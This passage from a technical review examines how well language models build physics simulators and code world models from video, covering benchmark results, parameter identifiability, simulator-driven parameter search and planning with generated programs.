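| GPT-5 | Object list | 33.65 → 30.55 | 3.50 → 1.98 |
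| Gemini 3 Pro | Object list | 36.20 → 31.77 | 3.80 → 1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Object list | 36.20 → 31.80 | 2.39 → 1.65 |
| GPT-5 | Later frame | 28.23 → 26.94 | 2.70 → 1.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Later frame | 30.28 → 27.40 | 2.90 → 2.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Later frame | 28.46 → 28.31 | 1.95 → 1.65 |

In all six comparisons, the flow error improved while the judge's score got worse. Models with less information should reproduce the motion less well, so the judge's score is more believable than the flow error here.

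The flow error may also understate how much the choice of engine matters. Liang and colleagues found that the same scenes were difficult with every drawing tool, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, and took this as a sign that their conclusions about motion are robust. But a frozen video's error depends only on how much the original moves, so the scenes would rank in exactly the same order for five tools that all produced frozen videos.

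The researchers sensibly recommend using the flow error together with the judge's score, but the judges also disagree with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, rated the programs by GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro above the videos from Veo 3.1, a video generator. The two alternative judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-Plus, both ranked Veo first. Whether code beat video generation in this study therefore depends on which model judged the results.

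### Later comparisons

None of the main benchmarks for rebuilding videos tests both methods on the same tasks. *PhysCodeGym* requires a solver in every task, BVB forbids simulation, and *4DCodeBench* allows either. The most useful later evidence comes from systems that answer questions about videos.

*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works mostly with derived formulas. It tracks the objects in a video and describes their motion as a series of segments separated by collisions. An object in the air follows the ballistic formula, and an object on the ground slows through friction until it stops. For example, a block that starts at 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.2 stops after 1.02 seconds and 1.02 metres. At each collision, the system calculates new speeds from the masses and restitution, then starts the next segment.

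The system has to estimate the starting speeds, friction, restitution and mass ratios by adjusting them until the calculated motion matches the video. The researchers tested it on 100 scenes from CLEVRER, which pairs simulated videos of colliding shapes with questions about them. The system answered 73.10% of the questions correctly when it calculated the motion with formulas, and 30.80% when the researchers replaced the formulas with fixed-step integration.

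This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of formulas with time-stepping, and the formulas scored 42 points higher, probably because parameters are harder to fit through a long chain of steps. To calculate how a small change in starting speed affects the end of a 5-second clip, a program with a step of 0.01 seconds has to trace that change through 500 steps, while a program that uses formulas traces it only from one collision to the next. If the parameters were already known, time-stepping would give nearly the same motion as the formulas.

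A related system in *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better fitting solves much of this problem. Its simulator also handles cloth, ropes and fluids. The system fits the parameters by running the simulation with many different values, keeping those that match the video best and trying new values near them, so it never has to trace a change back through the simulation's steps.

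On the same 1,000 CLEVRER videos, the simulator-based system answered 80.82% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.55% for *PhysMind*. Both used Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 34.32% when it answered directly. The simulator may not explain the whole difference between the two systems, because the simulator-based system receives the questions before it builds the scene and can focus on the relevant details. Still, the result shows that a stepped simulator can do at least as well as formulas on these scenes.

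Both research groups also tested the model with the tracked motion but without letting it run anything. Accuracy fell most on counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if one of the objects weren't there. In *PhysMind*, accuracy on these fell from 71.89% to 16.22%, while accuracy on predictions barely changed. In the simulator-based system, it was 70.81% with the simulated world and 9.73% without it. Random guessing gets about 10%, because a question counts as correct only if the model judges every option correctly.

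Running a model of the scene therefore made a large difference on these questions, whether the model used formulas or time steps. In a video-generation example from *RealWonder* (2026), a drifting plume of smoke changed direction as instructed with the paper's physics simulator, but didn't turn at all with only a text instruction. This is a single example, and it compares the simulator only with text, so it doesn't show how a scripted path would have done.

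### What an engine leaves to the model

A physics engine computes the motion and collisions, but the model still has to choose the objects, their shapes and positions, the camera, the starting speeds and the physical parameters.

The model also has to be able to use the engine. Liang and colleagues tried Unreal Engine, a large game engine, but the models couldn't produce stable simulations within a few attempts without human help. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65.5 on a physics benchmark for generated videos and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.5, although both used Blender and the same video generator.

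A working engine doesn't guarantee that things move in the right place or at the right time. In *PhysCodeGym*, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.805 for reproducing the right events but only 0.324 for matching the moving areas in the video. Some scenes with perfect scores for objects and events still had solids passing into each other or energy that increased without a cause.

Such faults can be hard to see. In a task from *WorldSolver* (2026), a benchmark where agents write solvers, a square of cloth falls onto a sharp edge and a point. Qwen-3.8-Max's result looked like draped cloth, but parts of the cloth had turned inside out and passed into the obstacles.

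Liang and colleagues also compared the physical parameters in the models' programs with the true ones. Gravity was exactly right, but the errors in restitution and starting speed were large compared with the average values of those parameters. A model can get gravity right without measuring it, by using the standard value. Restitution and starting speed differ from scene to scene, so the model has to work them out from the frames.

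The physics engine can't correct errors in the values a model gives it. If the model sets the starting speed of a sliding block 30% too high, the block slides 69% too far, because the stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed.

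## Can models infer the numbers that a simulator needs?

A simulator computes motion from physical parameters. An agent that has only a video has to do the inverse and infer the parameters from the motion. It can get some of them wrong, and it can't infer others at all, because different values would produce the same video.

### How far one wrong number carries

Consider the ball dropped from 1 metre. Each bounce multiplies its height by e², where e is the restitution, so it rises to e^(2n) metres after n bounces. If the true restitution is 0.8 but the agent reads it as 0.7, the prediction soon goes wrong:

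| | e = 0.8 | e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Height after 1 bounce | 64.0 cm | 49.0 cm |
| Height after 2 bounces | 41.0 cm | 24.0 cm |
| Height after 5 bounces | 10.7 cm | 2.8 cm |
| Time to rest | 4.06 s | 2.56 s |

Both columns use the same law. The height is 23% too low after one bounce and 74% too low after five, because the error compounds with each bounce.

The accuracy of an agent's restitution estimate depends on what it measures. The first flight after the impact lasts 0.722 seconds. If the agent places the landing one frame late in a 30-frame-per-second video, it gets a restitution of 0.84. If it times the four flights between the first and fifth impacts together, the same one-frame error gives 0.806. Heights also work well because the ball barely moves near the top of its flight. Reading the first rebound as 61 centimetres instead of 64 gives a restitution of 0.78 and a predicted fifth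 rebound of 8.4 centimetres.

A path fitted to the footage doesn't need a coefficient of restitution, e, so it avoids this mistake, but it can't predict what would happen with a softer floor or a second ball. It can still help in building a simulator, because dividing one stored rebound height by the one before it gives e².

### Numbers that the footage doesn't contain

A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it fits the observations. The mass of the bouncing ball isn't identifiable, because it doesn't affect the motion when there is no air resistance. Often the footage determines a combination of parameters but not the separate values:

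| Scene | What the motion determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ball bouncing without air resistance | Restitution | Mass |
| The same ball, with no known length in the picture | Gravity divided by the scale of the scene | Gravity and scale |
| Ball falling through air | Drag coefficient divided by mass | Drag coefficient and mass |
| Block sliding to a stop on a level floor | Friction times gravity | Friction and gravity |
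| Two pucks colliding on ice | Ratio of the masses | Both masses |
| Weight swinging on a spring | Stiffness divided by mass | Stiffness and mass |

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sliding block. If the block slows by 1.96 metres per second every second, its friction coefficient could be 0.2 on Earth or 1.21 on the Moon. An agent that assumes Earth's gravity and tries many friction values will find that 0.2 fits far better than nearby values. If it assumes the Moon's gravity, it will find an equally sharp best fit at 1.21. As Li and colleagues note, a sharp best fit for one parameter doesn't show that the footage determines both friction and gravity.

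Repeating the same kind of observation doesn't help either. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) estimated several properties of thrown objects from their free flight. After eight throws, the error had fallen to 1% of the initial uncertainty for the centre of mass, but only to 74% for the absolute mass.

Even an identifiable parameter may need the right kind of footage. In *Physics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that reduce each frame to one number for an object's position. The network might stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, which can make the wrong physical parameters fit. The researchers proved that this can't happen if the object passes each position in some range at least three times, at three different speeds. A weight that keeps swinging does this within two full cycles, so one clip is enough.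 The researchers also show that three sufficiently different clips are needed for motion that doesn't swing back, such as a door drifting shut on a strong closer.

An agent still has to give the physics engine a mass, even if the footage doesn't determine one. Any value works for the lone ball, but the guess matters once the ball hits something else.

### How well models read the numbers

*VisPhyWorld* showed models getting gravity right while misjudging restitution and starting speed. *PhySimCode* (Kundu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. It evaluated ten models on 2,430 videos, 15 for each of 162 phenomena, including pendulums, gears and falling dominoes. A model sees frames from a simulated video, then has to explain the physics, list the parameters and write Python code that reproduces the scene. It also gets the name of the engine and a code template, but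 it has to answer in a single response, without running its code and correcting it.

Three other language models rated the stated laws on a scale from 1 to 5. The ten models scored between 4.27 and 4.93 for stating laws correctly, but only between 1.51 and 2.47 for matching the laws in the video. Gemma-3-12B scored highest for correctness but 1.90 for matching. A model can score high on correctness and low on matching if, for example, it states Hooke's law perfectly for a scene without a spring. The matching scores may be slightly too low, because the judges sometimes marked a model down for using Newton's formulation where the reference used Lagrange's, although both describe the same motion.

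The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered only 7.7% of the parameters to within 20% of their true values, although 98.8% of its programs ran without errors. It listed a little under half of the parameters in the reference, and 18.5% of the values it gave for those were within 20% of the true value. For the other nine models, between 16% and 20% of the values for the reference parameters they listed were that accurate, so the models differed mainly in how many parameters they listed.

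Some of those correct values may have been guesses. If a benchmark draws masses uniformly between 0.5 and 2 kilograms, a model that always answers 1.25 will be within 20% of the true value about a third of the time.

Some parameters may also have been impossible to recover. Kundu and colleagues checked for this by changing each of 108 parameters by 10%, one at a time, and measuring how much the video changed. Every parameter had a visible effect, and they concluded that none was strictly unobservable. But changing one parameter at a time can't detect the combinations in the table above. For example, if two carts collide, making one 10% heavier changes the motion, but making both 10% heavier doesn't, so a model could get the ratio of the masses exactly right and both masses wrong.

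Showing the models more frames had mixed effects. Qwen3-VL-30B's share of accurate values peaked at 32 frames and was lower at 80. InternVL3.5-30B's share rose from 12.6% with 8 frames to 16.8% with 60.

The ten models are older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026. Kundu and colleagues also ran four newer models on ten videos that they had picked for difficulty, with 77 parameters in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is included for comparison:

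| Model | Parameters within 20% | Matching the laws (out of 5) | Image similarity (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 (18.2%) | 3.00 | 0.855 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 (13.0%) | 2.67 | 0.863 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7 (9.1%) | 2.40 | 0.781 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 (5.2%) | 2.80 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 (5.2%) | 1.77 | 0.802 |

All four newer models matched the laws better than Sonnet, and their programs always ran. The counts of recovered parameters are too small to rank the models reliably. Still, GPT-6 Astra's videos looked most like the originals, but it recovered no more parameters than Sonnet, so a close visual match is poor evidence that the numbers are right.

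This kind of test is harder to run on real videos. *IRIS* (2026), a benchmark of real videos, has to calculate the friction of a sliding cone from the angle of the slope and the cone's acceleration in the footage, so its reference values contain tracking errors.

### Searching with the simulator

An agent can also find parameters by trial and error, as the simulator-based system in *Asking the World* did. Suppose it knows the ball's restitution is between 0.6 and 0.9. It tries the midpoint, 0.75, and the simulated ball rebounds to 56 centimetres instead of 64. A restitution of 0.825 gives 68 centimetres, 0.7875 gives 62, and 0.806 gives 65. After four runs, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value.

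This search works very well when only one number is missing. Li and colleagues used it to measure gravity, friction and starting speed in videos where everything else about the scene was known. On simulated videos with known answers, the errors were 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed. The method keeps only the 10% of results in each scene that constrain the parameter best, so errors on an ordinary video are probably larger. When many values fit about equally well, it reports a limit or labels the parameter unidentifiable.

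The search is much harder when several parameters are unknown. Testing every combination of five values for each of 12 parameters would take 244 million runs, so a practical method needs carefully chosen guesses. *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) uses a language model to choose them.

Their main task shows bottles, wine glasses and martini glasses on a tray. A pusher hits the tray in one video, and the system must predict which objects will stay upright in a different arrangement with a different push. It knows the masses, but not the sliding friction, stiffness, damping or rotational inertia of each type of object, which makes 12 unknowns. The search has four steps:

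1. The language model reads the paths of the objects and writes a Python program containing a guess for each parameter.
2. The physics engine MuJoCo runs the program for two seconds of simulated time.
3. The system measures the distance between the simulated and observed paths.
4. It adds the program and its error to the prompt, and the language model writes a new version with different values.

The search stops when the error falls below 0.1 or after 30 rounds, and the system keeps the best values. A vision-language model then infers the new arrangement from images in up to five rounds, and a final simulation shows which objects fall. In the main experiments, the simulator supplied the paths directly, so the language model didn't have to measure them from pixels.

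The log that Cherian and colleagues publish is weak evidence for their claim that a language model searches well because it knows what names such as "sliding friction" mean. After the first round, the errors were 3.16 for the martini glass, 1.9 for the bottle and 0.24 for the wine glass. The model then changed all four parameters of every object by small amounts, even for the wine glass, which already fitted well. Its comments mostly restate the change, as in "slight increase in friction".

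### Better predictions without the right parameters

The next table gives the overlap between the predicted and true sets of upright objects, averaged over 100 problems. Here the system received the true arrangement, so only the physical parameters differ. CMA-ES is a standard search method that samples a group of candidates and moves towards the best ones.

| How the parameters were chosen | Score (%) |
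|---|---|
| At random | 50.8 |
| Best of 30 random tries | 72.0 |
| CMA-ES | 75.8 |
| LLMPhy with o1-mini | 77.5 |
| LLMPhy with Phi-4 | 79.8 |

Most of the gain came from running the simulator and keeping the best fit, which works even with random guesses. The language models scored 2 to 4 points higher than CMA-ES, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

For the complete task, Cherian and colleagues report 66.3% for LLMPhy and 59.7% for CMA-ES. But LLMPhy used GPT-4.1 to work out the arrangement, while CMA-ES used the weaker GPT-4o. When both used GPT-4o, LLMPhy scored 62.0%.

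The search was much less successful at finding the true parameters. This table gives the average errors. The last column shows what an agent would get by always guessing the middle of the range, if the true values were spread evenly:

| Parameter | Range | LLMPhy | CMA-ES | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding friction | 0.1 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Rotational inertia | 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
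| Stiffness | 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Damping | 0 to 10 | 2.87 | 2.67 | 2.5 |

By this measure, neither method beat a fixed guess on any parameter. Yet the values they found predicted the falls much better than random values did. The searches probably found combinations that produce roughly the right motion, such as too much friction offset by too little damping. The paper's title calls the method "parameter-identifiable", but these errors don't support that description.

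Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of parameters produce indistinguishable motion in their experiments with a real robot pushing boxes on a tray. They therefore judged LLMPhy by its predictions for other push speeds, which were better than those of the standard methods. The only parameter they could check was the mass of one box, about 18 grams. CMA-ES estimated 0.76 grams, another standard method 49.1, and LLMPhy 8.7 or 12.0, depending on the language model. A language model can draw on what cardboard boxes typically weigh, which helps when the motion doesn't determine the mass. But relying on prior knowledge caused ChatGPT-5.1 to make an error in *QuantiPhy*, where it assumed Earth's gravity for the slow-falling basketball instead of measuring the acceleration.

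More informative motion can make the true values easier to find. *Vid2Sid* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare videos of a robot and its simulation following the same commands. In one round, the model identified the simulated finger as sluggish and cut the friction setting from 143 to 25 and the damping from 190 to 30, which reduced the error by 59%. When the researchers replaced the robot with a second simulation whose parameters they knew, the average parameter error was 8.7% for the finger and 12.4% for a soft tentacle. Standard search methods had errors between 28% and 98%, often because they settled on wrong values that compensated for each other. *Vid2Sid* had only four parameters to find, and it could vary the robot's movements between rounds.

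### What the search costs

Running the simulator usually takes less time than querying the model. Each round of LLMPhy took about a minute with OpenAI's models, so a 30-round search can take half an hour for one scene. The open models took five to ten minutes per round. CMA-ES needs far less computing, but it still performed worse than LLMPhy on the complete task after 100 rounds.

*Vid2Sid* is faster. The language model adds about 11 seconds per round, and a ten-round search takes under ten minutes and costs $0.14, which is reasonable for one robot. Running a search for each of the 2,430 videos in *PhySimCode*, one after another at ten minutes each, would take about 17 days and cost about $340.

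Letting a language model choose the starting values and an ordinary search program refine them may work better than using either alone. In the tray experiments, the strongest language model found good values early, but the search program CMA-ES reached a lower path error in longer runs.

### When the search fits the wrong cause

If the simulator leaves out a force, the search will adjust the remaining parameters to compensate. Suppose a light ball has a restitution of 0.9 and enough air resistance to limit its falling speed to 9 metres per second. Dropped from 1 metre, it rebounds to 66 centimetres. A simulator without air resistance matches this rebound with a restitution of 0.81. The error is hard to detect from the timing, because air resistance lengthens the fall by only 0.009 seconds, less than a third of a video frame.

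The mistake becomes obvious when the ball falls from 3 metres. The real ball rebounds to 1.44 metres, and the simulated one to 1.99 metres. No single restitution value fits both drops, because the simulation leaves out air resistance.

If the original clip shows a second bounce, it contains a clue that the simulator's law may be wrong. Air resistance matters less at lower speeds, so matching the second rebound takes a restitution of 0.84 instead of 0.81. When a supposedly constant number has to change between bounces, the agent should check the law before refining the number.

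Qiu and colleagues ran into the same limit when they put their tentacle under water. The simulator's simple drag formula couldn't reproduce how the water moved, so no setting of the available parameters was right and better guesses couldn't help. All six search methods ended with similar errors, between 72 and 81 pixels.

The error measure can also hide wrong parameter values. A block that starts at 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.2 stops after 1.02 metres, and so does one that starts at 2.45 metres per second with a coefficient of 0.3. A search has to compare the blocks' positions over time, not just where they stop, to tell these two cases apart, because the faster block stops about 0.2 seconds sooner.

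A search that controls the experiment can lower its error without improving the simulator. In *Vid2Sid*, the language model could choose how far the robot moved, and smaller movements produce smaller differences between the videos. Qiu and colleagues therefore set a minimum movement and tested the final parameters on commands the search had not used.

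## Which programs still work at later times and under changed conditions?

A program that reproduces a clip may still fail after the clip ends or when something in the scene changes. *4DCodeBench* mostly did not test this. Studies that do test it rarely compare programs that simulate the motion with programs that describe it by formula, so the reasons to expect a difference between the two come mainly from physics.

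### A block that slides to a stop

The earlier block starts at 2 metres per second and slides 1.02 metres before friction stops it after 1.02 seconds. If a video shows only the first 0.8 seconds, an agent can fit the distance perfectly with 2t − 0.98t². But this parabola peaks at 1.02 seconds and then falls, so it predicts that the block will be back at its starting point after 2.04 seconds and 2.8 metres behind it after 3 seconds.

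The derived formula contains the same parabola, but it also keeps the block's position constant once it has stopped, because friction can't set a stationary block moving. The formula also works for other starting speeds. At 4 metres per second, the block slides for 2.04 seconds and covers 4.08 metres, four times as far as before.

A simulator gets the same results by reducing the block's speed a little at each step, but only if it checks whether the block has stopped. Without that check, it moves the block backwards just as the fitted parabola does, so computing the motion step by step does not make up for a missing rule.

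The simulator has an advantage when something new happens, such as a collision. With a wall 3 metres from the start, the slow block never reaches it, but the fast one hits it at 2.06 metres per second. The formula puts the fast block 1.08 metres beyond the wall, while a simulator that includes the wall detects the collision with its contact test.

Even then, the footage of the slow block contains no information about the wall's restitution. The fast block stops 27 centimetres from the wall if the restitution is 0.5, and 69 centimetres if it is 0.8. A simulator that is right about everything in the clip can therefore still mispredict the first event that the clip doesn't show. No method predicts positions accurately for long in a chaotic scene.

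### Code and video on the same scenes

In *MPMWorlds*, Kovačič and Ellis (2026) tested two models on predicting the rest of a 10-second clip from its first 2.5 seconds. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote a simulator in Python. A video diffusion model with 14 billion parameters, LongCat, generated the missing frames directly. The experiment didn't include programs that describe the motion directly with formulas, so it can't show whether simulators work better than those programs.

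The clips are two-dimensional scenes of water, sand, snow, elastic blocks, fountains and moving obstacles, all made with the material point method. The researchers wrote 35 simulations by hand, used language models to expand them into about 9,200 scenes, and varied the numbers in each to produce 95,805 clips. They fine-tuned both models on 10,000 examples and tested them on scene families that neither had seen. For each test clip, the code model wrote 15 programs, and the researchers kept the one that best matched the visible 2.5 seconds.

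In some runs, the models also received a description of the scene, with each object's shape, position, material and starting speed. Each cell in the table gives the result for code, then for video. Lower values are better, except for overlap.

| Information besides the footage | Clips with anomalies | Collapse | Motion error | Colour error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 0.371 / 0.862 | 0.163 / 0.366 | 0.254 / 0.298 | 0.188 / 0.251 | 0.512 / 0.611 |
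| Description without materials | 0.250 / 0.954 | 0.125 / 0.399 | 0.289 / 0.295 | 0.190 / 0.274 | 0.476 / 0.594 |
| Description without positions | 0.258 / 0.882 | 0.114 / 0.338 | 0.295 / 0.271 | 0.267 / 0.249 | 0.391 / 0.606 |
| None | 0.276 / 0.711 | 0.095 / 0.427 | 0.349 / 0.345 | 0.333 / 0.293 | 0.316 / 0.578 |

An anomaly is a sudden local change in appearance much larger than the change in the true video at that moment. Collapse is the largest share of its visible area that any object loses. Code did far better than the video model on both measures. In the video model's clips, bouncing blocks often faded away, and separate materials sometimes merged. A simulator doesn't easily lose a block, because the block's particles stay in the simulation's state until a rule removes them.

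However, a frozen picture would get a perfect score on both measures, since nothing in it jumps or shrinks. Similarly, frozen videos got low flow errors in *VisPhyWorld*. This bias toward stillness may explain why the code model had fewer anomalies when it had less information, even though its overlap got worse.

Code did less well on the other three measures. The video model had better overlap in every condition. When the models had only the footage, the video model was also more accurate on colour and about equal on motion. The programs were more accurate on motion and colour only when the model had a description of where the objects were.

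Removing the positions from the description lowered the programs' overlap from 0.512 to 0.391. In one example, a program misplaced a set of pegs, so everything that hit them went the wrong way. Removing the materials had a smaller effect overall. Results hardly changed for scenes with liquids but got clearly worse for those with sand, snow and elastic objects. The video model's results changed much less in both cases, so it probably made little use of the description.

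Kovačič and Ellis also built a gate that chooses between the two predictions for each clip. It uses the program's continuation if the program reproduces the visible 2.5 seconds well enough, and the video model's otherwise. They set the cut-off on separate clips. The gate did better than either model alone on every measure, so a good match with the footage was some evidence of a good continuation.

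It isn't clear how much the gate helped, because the published figures are inconsistent. When the models had only the footage, the gate designed to maximize overlap selected the video model for almost every clip. It should therefore have scored about the same as the video model, but it scored 0.617 and the video model scored 0.578.

The comparison also favours code in one respect, since all the videos came from the kind of program the code model learned to write. But a model with 7 billion parameters is small by the standards of late 2026, and current agents may be much better at reading positions from the footage.

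### When the physics changes

Predicting the effect of a change is often easier than dealing with it. A vehicle with all its wheels driven can climb slopes of up to 39 degrees when the friction coefficient is 0.8. If ice lowers the coefficient to 0.1, the limit drops to 6 degrees. Changing that one number in a simulator is enough to show that the vehicle will slide back on a steeper slope, but getting it up may take spikes, a winch or a faster run-up.

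*PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make this kind of repair. Each of its 36 tasks starts with a Python program that builds and controls a structure or machine in Box2D and works in the original environment. Each task also has four harder versions of that environment, made by changing up to about ten physical parameters at a time, such as friction or the strength of materials. The original program fails in all 144 harder versions.

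The agents had 20 attempts to fix the program. They didn't know which parameters had changed, but after each attempt they got a report on what had failed, when, and by how much. Box2D makes the predictions in this benchmark, so the code is a design rather than a world model. The results therefore show how well agents adapt code to new physics, but not whether a program's own predictions remain accurate.

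The best result on all 144 versions was 35.9%, by Qwen3-14B with Reflexion, a method in which the model analyses each failure in writing before trying again. Without Reflexion, it solved 32.0%. GPT-5.5, now an older model, attempted only the 24 versions involving statics and solved 16, while Qwen3-14B solved 9. A version counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded.

Small models score low partly because the researchers adjusted each task until Qwen3-4B failed it twice. All the tasks are solvable, though, as Claude Code, a coding agent, found a working program for every version without a 20-attempt limit.

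Agents did much better when they tested each revision. Under Self-Refine, the model revised its code up to five times before each test, and no model solved more than 7.1% of the versions. In 41% of the failed runs with the plain method, the agent kept submitting close variants of an early design.

Zhan and colleagues then told the agents exactly which parameters had changed and what the new values were. This helped the smallest model, whose success rate with the plain method rose from 1.6% to 10.0%. But the best success rate with this information was 14.6%, lower than the best rate without it, 17.9%. The researchers conclude that redesigning the mechanism is harder than working out what has changed.

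That may be true, but the evidence is limited. This part of the study covered only about 48 versions, so the difference between the two best results is one or two tasks. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of the exact values.

### Programs that respond to actions

An agent that has to choose between actions needs a program that predicts what each action will do. For the bouncing ball, that would be a function that takes the height, the speed and a possible tap of the hand, and returns the next height and speed. Three systems from 2024 and 2025 had language models write such functions. They all used roughly the same loop:

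1. Record transitions from the real environment, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Have a language model write a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. Run the function on the recorded states and actions, and compare the results with what really happened.
4. Show the language model a case that the function got wrong, let it repair the code, and test again.
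5. Let a planner try out many sequences of actions inside the program and carry out the most promising one in the real environment.

WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) collects transitions by acting in the environment while it learns. It keeps several versions of the program and, according to *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), gives priority to repairing those that already pass many tests or have had few repairs.

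Dainese and colleagues tested 18 environments, using a fixed set of recordings for each, usually ten short runs. The finished programs made predictions between ten thousand and a million times faster than a language model did.

Lehrach and colleagues applied the loop to board and card games. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the program from the rules in words and five recorded games. A planner then ran 1,000 simulations before each move. The planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games. One of the nine was gin rummy, where the program never passed all its tests, even after 500 calls to the language model. Gemini playing directly did even worse in that game.

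Physical environments were much harder. The programs that Dainese and colleagues generated with GPT-4 Turbo predicted 91% of the recorded outcomes in environments with a few distinct actions, but only 40% in environments with continuous actions. Most of the continuous-action environments involve simulated physics. The researchers also scored a planner that used the programs, on a scale where 0 matches acting at random and 1 matches planning with the true environment. The average score was 0.81 in environments with distinct actions and 0.26 in those with continuous actions.

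The planning score was always lower than the accuracy unless the program was perfect. In a simple monster-fighting game, a program with 71% accuracy had a planning score of 0.31. Another with 64% accuracy scored −0.06, so planning with it was no better than acting at random. A third program predicted everything correctly and scored 1. The imperfect programs often left out the end of the game, which occurs only once in each recording. If a program never predicts a win, a planner using it won't favor the moves that lead to one.

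### The wrong law

A program can also predict each step fairly well using the wrong law. Bai and Xiong (2026) found this in *VisualPatchWorld* when they tested six earlier methods, including the three above, on a two-link robot arm. The recordings contain both the joint angles and the fingertip's position. The angles determine the position through sines and cosines, but none of the 17 working programs that the earlier methods produced used a trigonometric function. They moved the fingertip directly, as if it were floating freely.

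This can look right at first. For example, an arm with two 0.12-metre links is stretched out to the right. If the shoulder turns by 0.1 radians, the fingertip moves up by 24 millimetres and left by about 1 millimetre, so a rule that moves it straight up by 24 millimetres per turn is almost correct. After 16 such turns, the real fingertip is nearly straight above the shoulder, 0.24 metres away, but the rule puts it 0.45 metres away, almost twice the length of the arm.

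Better constants can't fix this. The same turn moves the fingertip up when the arm points right and down when it points left, so a rule of this kind fits both cases best when it hardly moves the fingertip. In one test, the fingertip in the best program without trigonometry stayed almost still while the real one swept through an arc.

*VisualPatchWorld* chooses the physical law and its constants in separate steps. A language model writes six programs that differ in how the scene works. An ordinary fitting program then adjusts each program's constants to match the recordings, and the system keeps the program that best predicts five steps ahead on held-out recordings. An extra stage adds rules for contact and revises the program four times.

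The system faced four tasks. A dot has to reach a target in another room, an arm has to touch a target, a robot has to move a cube, and a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position. The figures are percentages of successful trials with the language model Qwen3.5. The first column shows what the planner achieves with an empty program that predicts no change at all, and the last shows what it achieves with the true simulator:

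| Task | Empty program | Best earlier method | Six programs, fitted | With the extra stage | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 5.2 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Arm | 16.4 | 49.6 | 88.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Cube | 69.2 | 69.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| T-shaped block | 0.0 | 23.2 | 12.8 | 92.3 | 96.8 |

The average with the extra stage was 91.8%, compared with 96.2% for the true simulator. The arm results depended on whether the language model proposed the right law. Qwen3.5 proposed it in every run, and the fitted links were within 3% of their true length. Qwen3-Coder never did, and its success rate stayed at 16.4%, the same as with the empty program.

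Bai and Xiong then had Qwen3-Coder write a list of 24 standard mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it saw any of the tasks. With that list in the prompt, its success rate on the arm rose to 84.4%. The model could already write the law but had not proposed it for this scene.

Physically implausible constants can be a sign that the law is wrong. In one experiment with the T-shaped block, the programs had the wrong law for how the disc moves, and the fitting program compensated by adjusting constants elsewhere in the programs. One program ended up with a friction coefficient of −0.13, which would make a sliding block speed up.

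In *Coding World Models with LLMs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), a small language model wrote a simulator of a pole balancing on a cart. After tuning, the simulator had a time step of −0.0000372, gravity of about −218 million and a pole length of 886. Where the pole's tilt affects the cart's speed, these values combine into a reasonable-looking factor of 9.2. But the program also uses the time step to update the cart's position, so the cart hardly moves.

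### Events missing from the recordings

A program can fit every recorded transition and still lead a planner to choose bad actions. The planner looks for the actions with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose actions whose results the program overestimates. Suppose a target is 1 metre away through a wall, or 3 metres away through a door. If the recordings contain no collision with the wall, a program that leaves the wall out can still pass every test, but the planner will choose the direct route every time.

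The two-room task came close to this case. Only 21 of its 892 recorded transitions involve contact with the wall. When Bai and Xiong tested 48 candidate programs by pushing the dot against the wall, 43 let it pass through. The selected programs still succeeded in about 94% of trials, so the damage was small in this task.

For the arm, leaving out the elbow's limit had a larger effect. The real elbow stops at 2.79 radians, or about 160 degrees. Two runs produced the same law with almost identical constants, but only one of the programs included the limit. Removing it lowered that program's success rate to 82.8%, and adding it to the other program raised its success rate to match the true simulator's. The prediction error on held-out recordings barely changed because the arm rarely reaches its limit in them, but a planner without the limit will try to bend the elbow further than it can go.

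*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured this effect in a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of games between competent players. A program without the rule can pass a test on random games with 100% accuracy, and is right about more than 98% of the positions its planner visits. But a planner using that program scored only 40% against one using the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match.

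If a rule affects a share r of the recorded games, the chance that none of N games involves it is (1 − r)^N. With r at 2.5%, that chance is 36% for 40 games, 8% for 100 and 0.6% for 200. The same formula applies to physical recordings. If one clip in 50 shows a ball hitting a wall, a set of 40 clips has a 45% chance of showing no hit.

More recordings make a test more likely to catch a missing rule, but they don't necessarily help a model find the rule. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini write the program 20 times from instructions that left out a rule. In ten cases, the recorded games happened to show the rule's effect, but the model didn't work out the rule from them, and none of those programs passed the test, even after repairs. Nine of the other ten passed and then did badly in play. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed.

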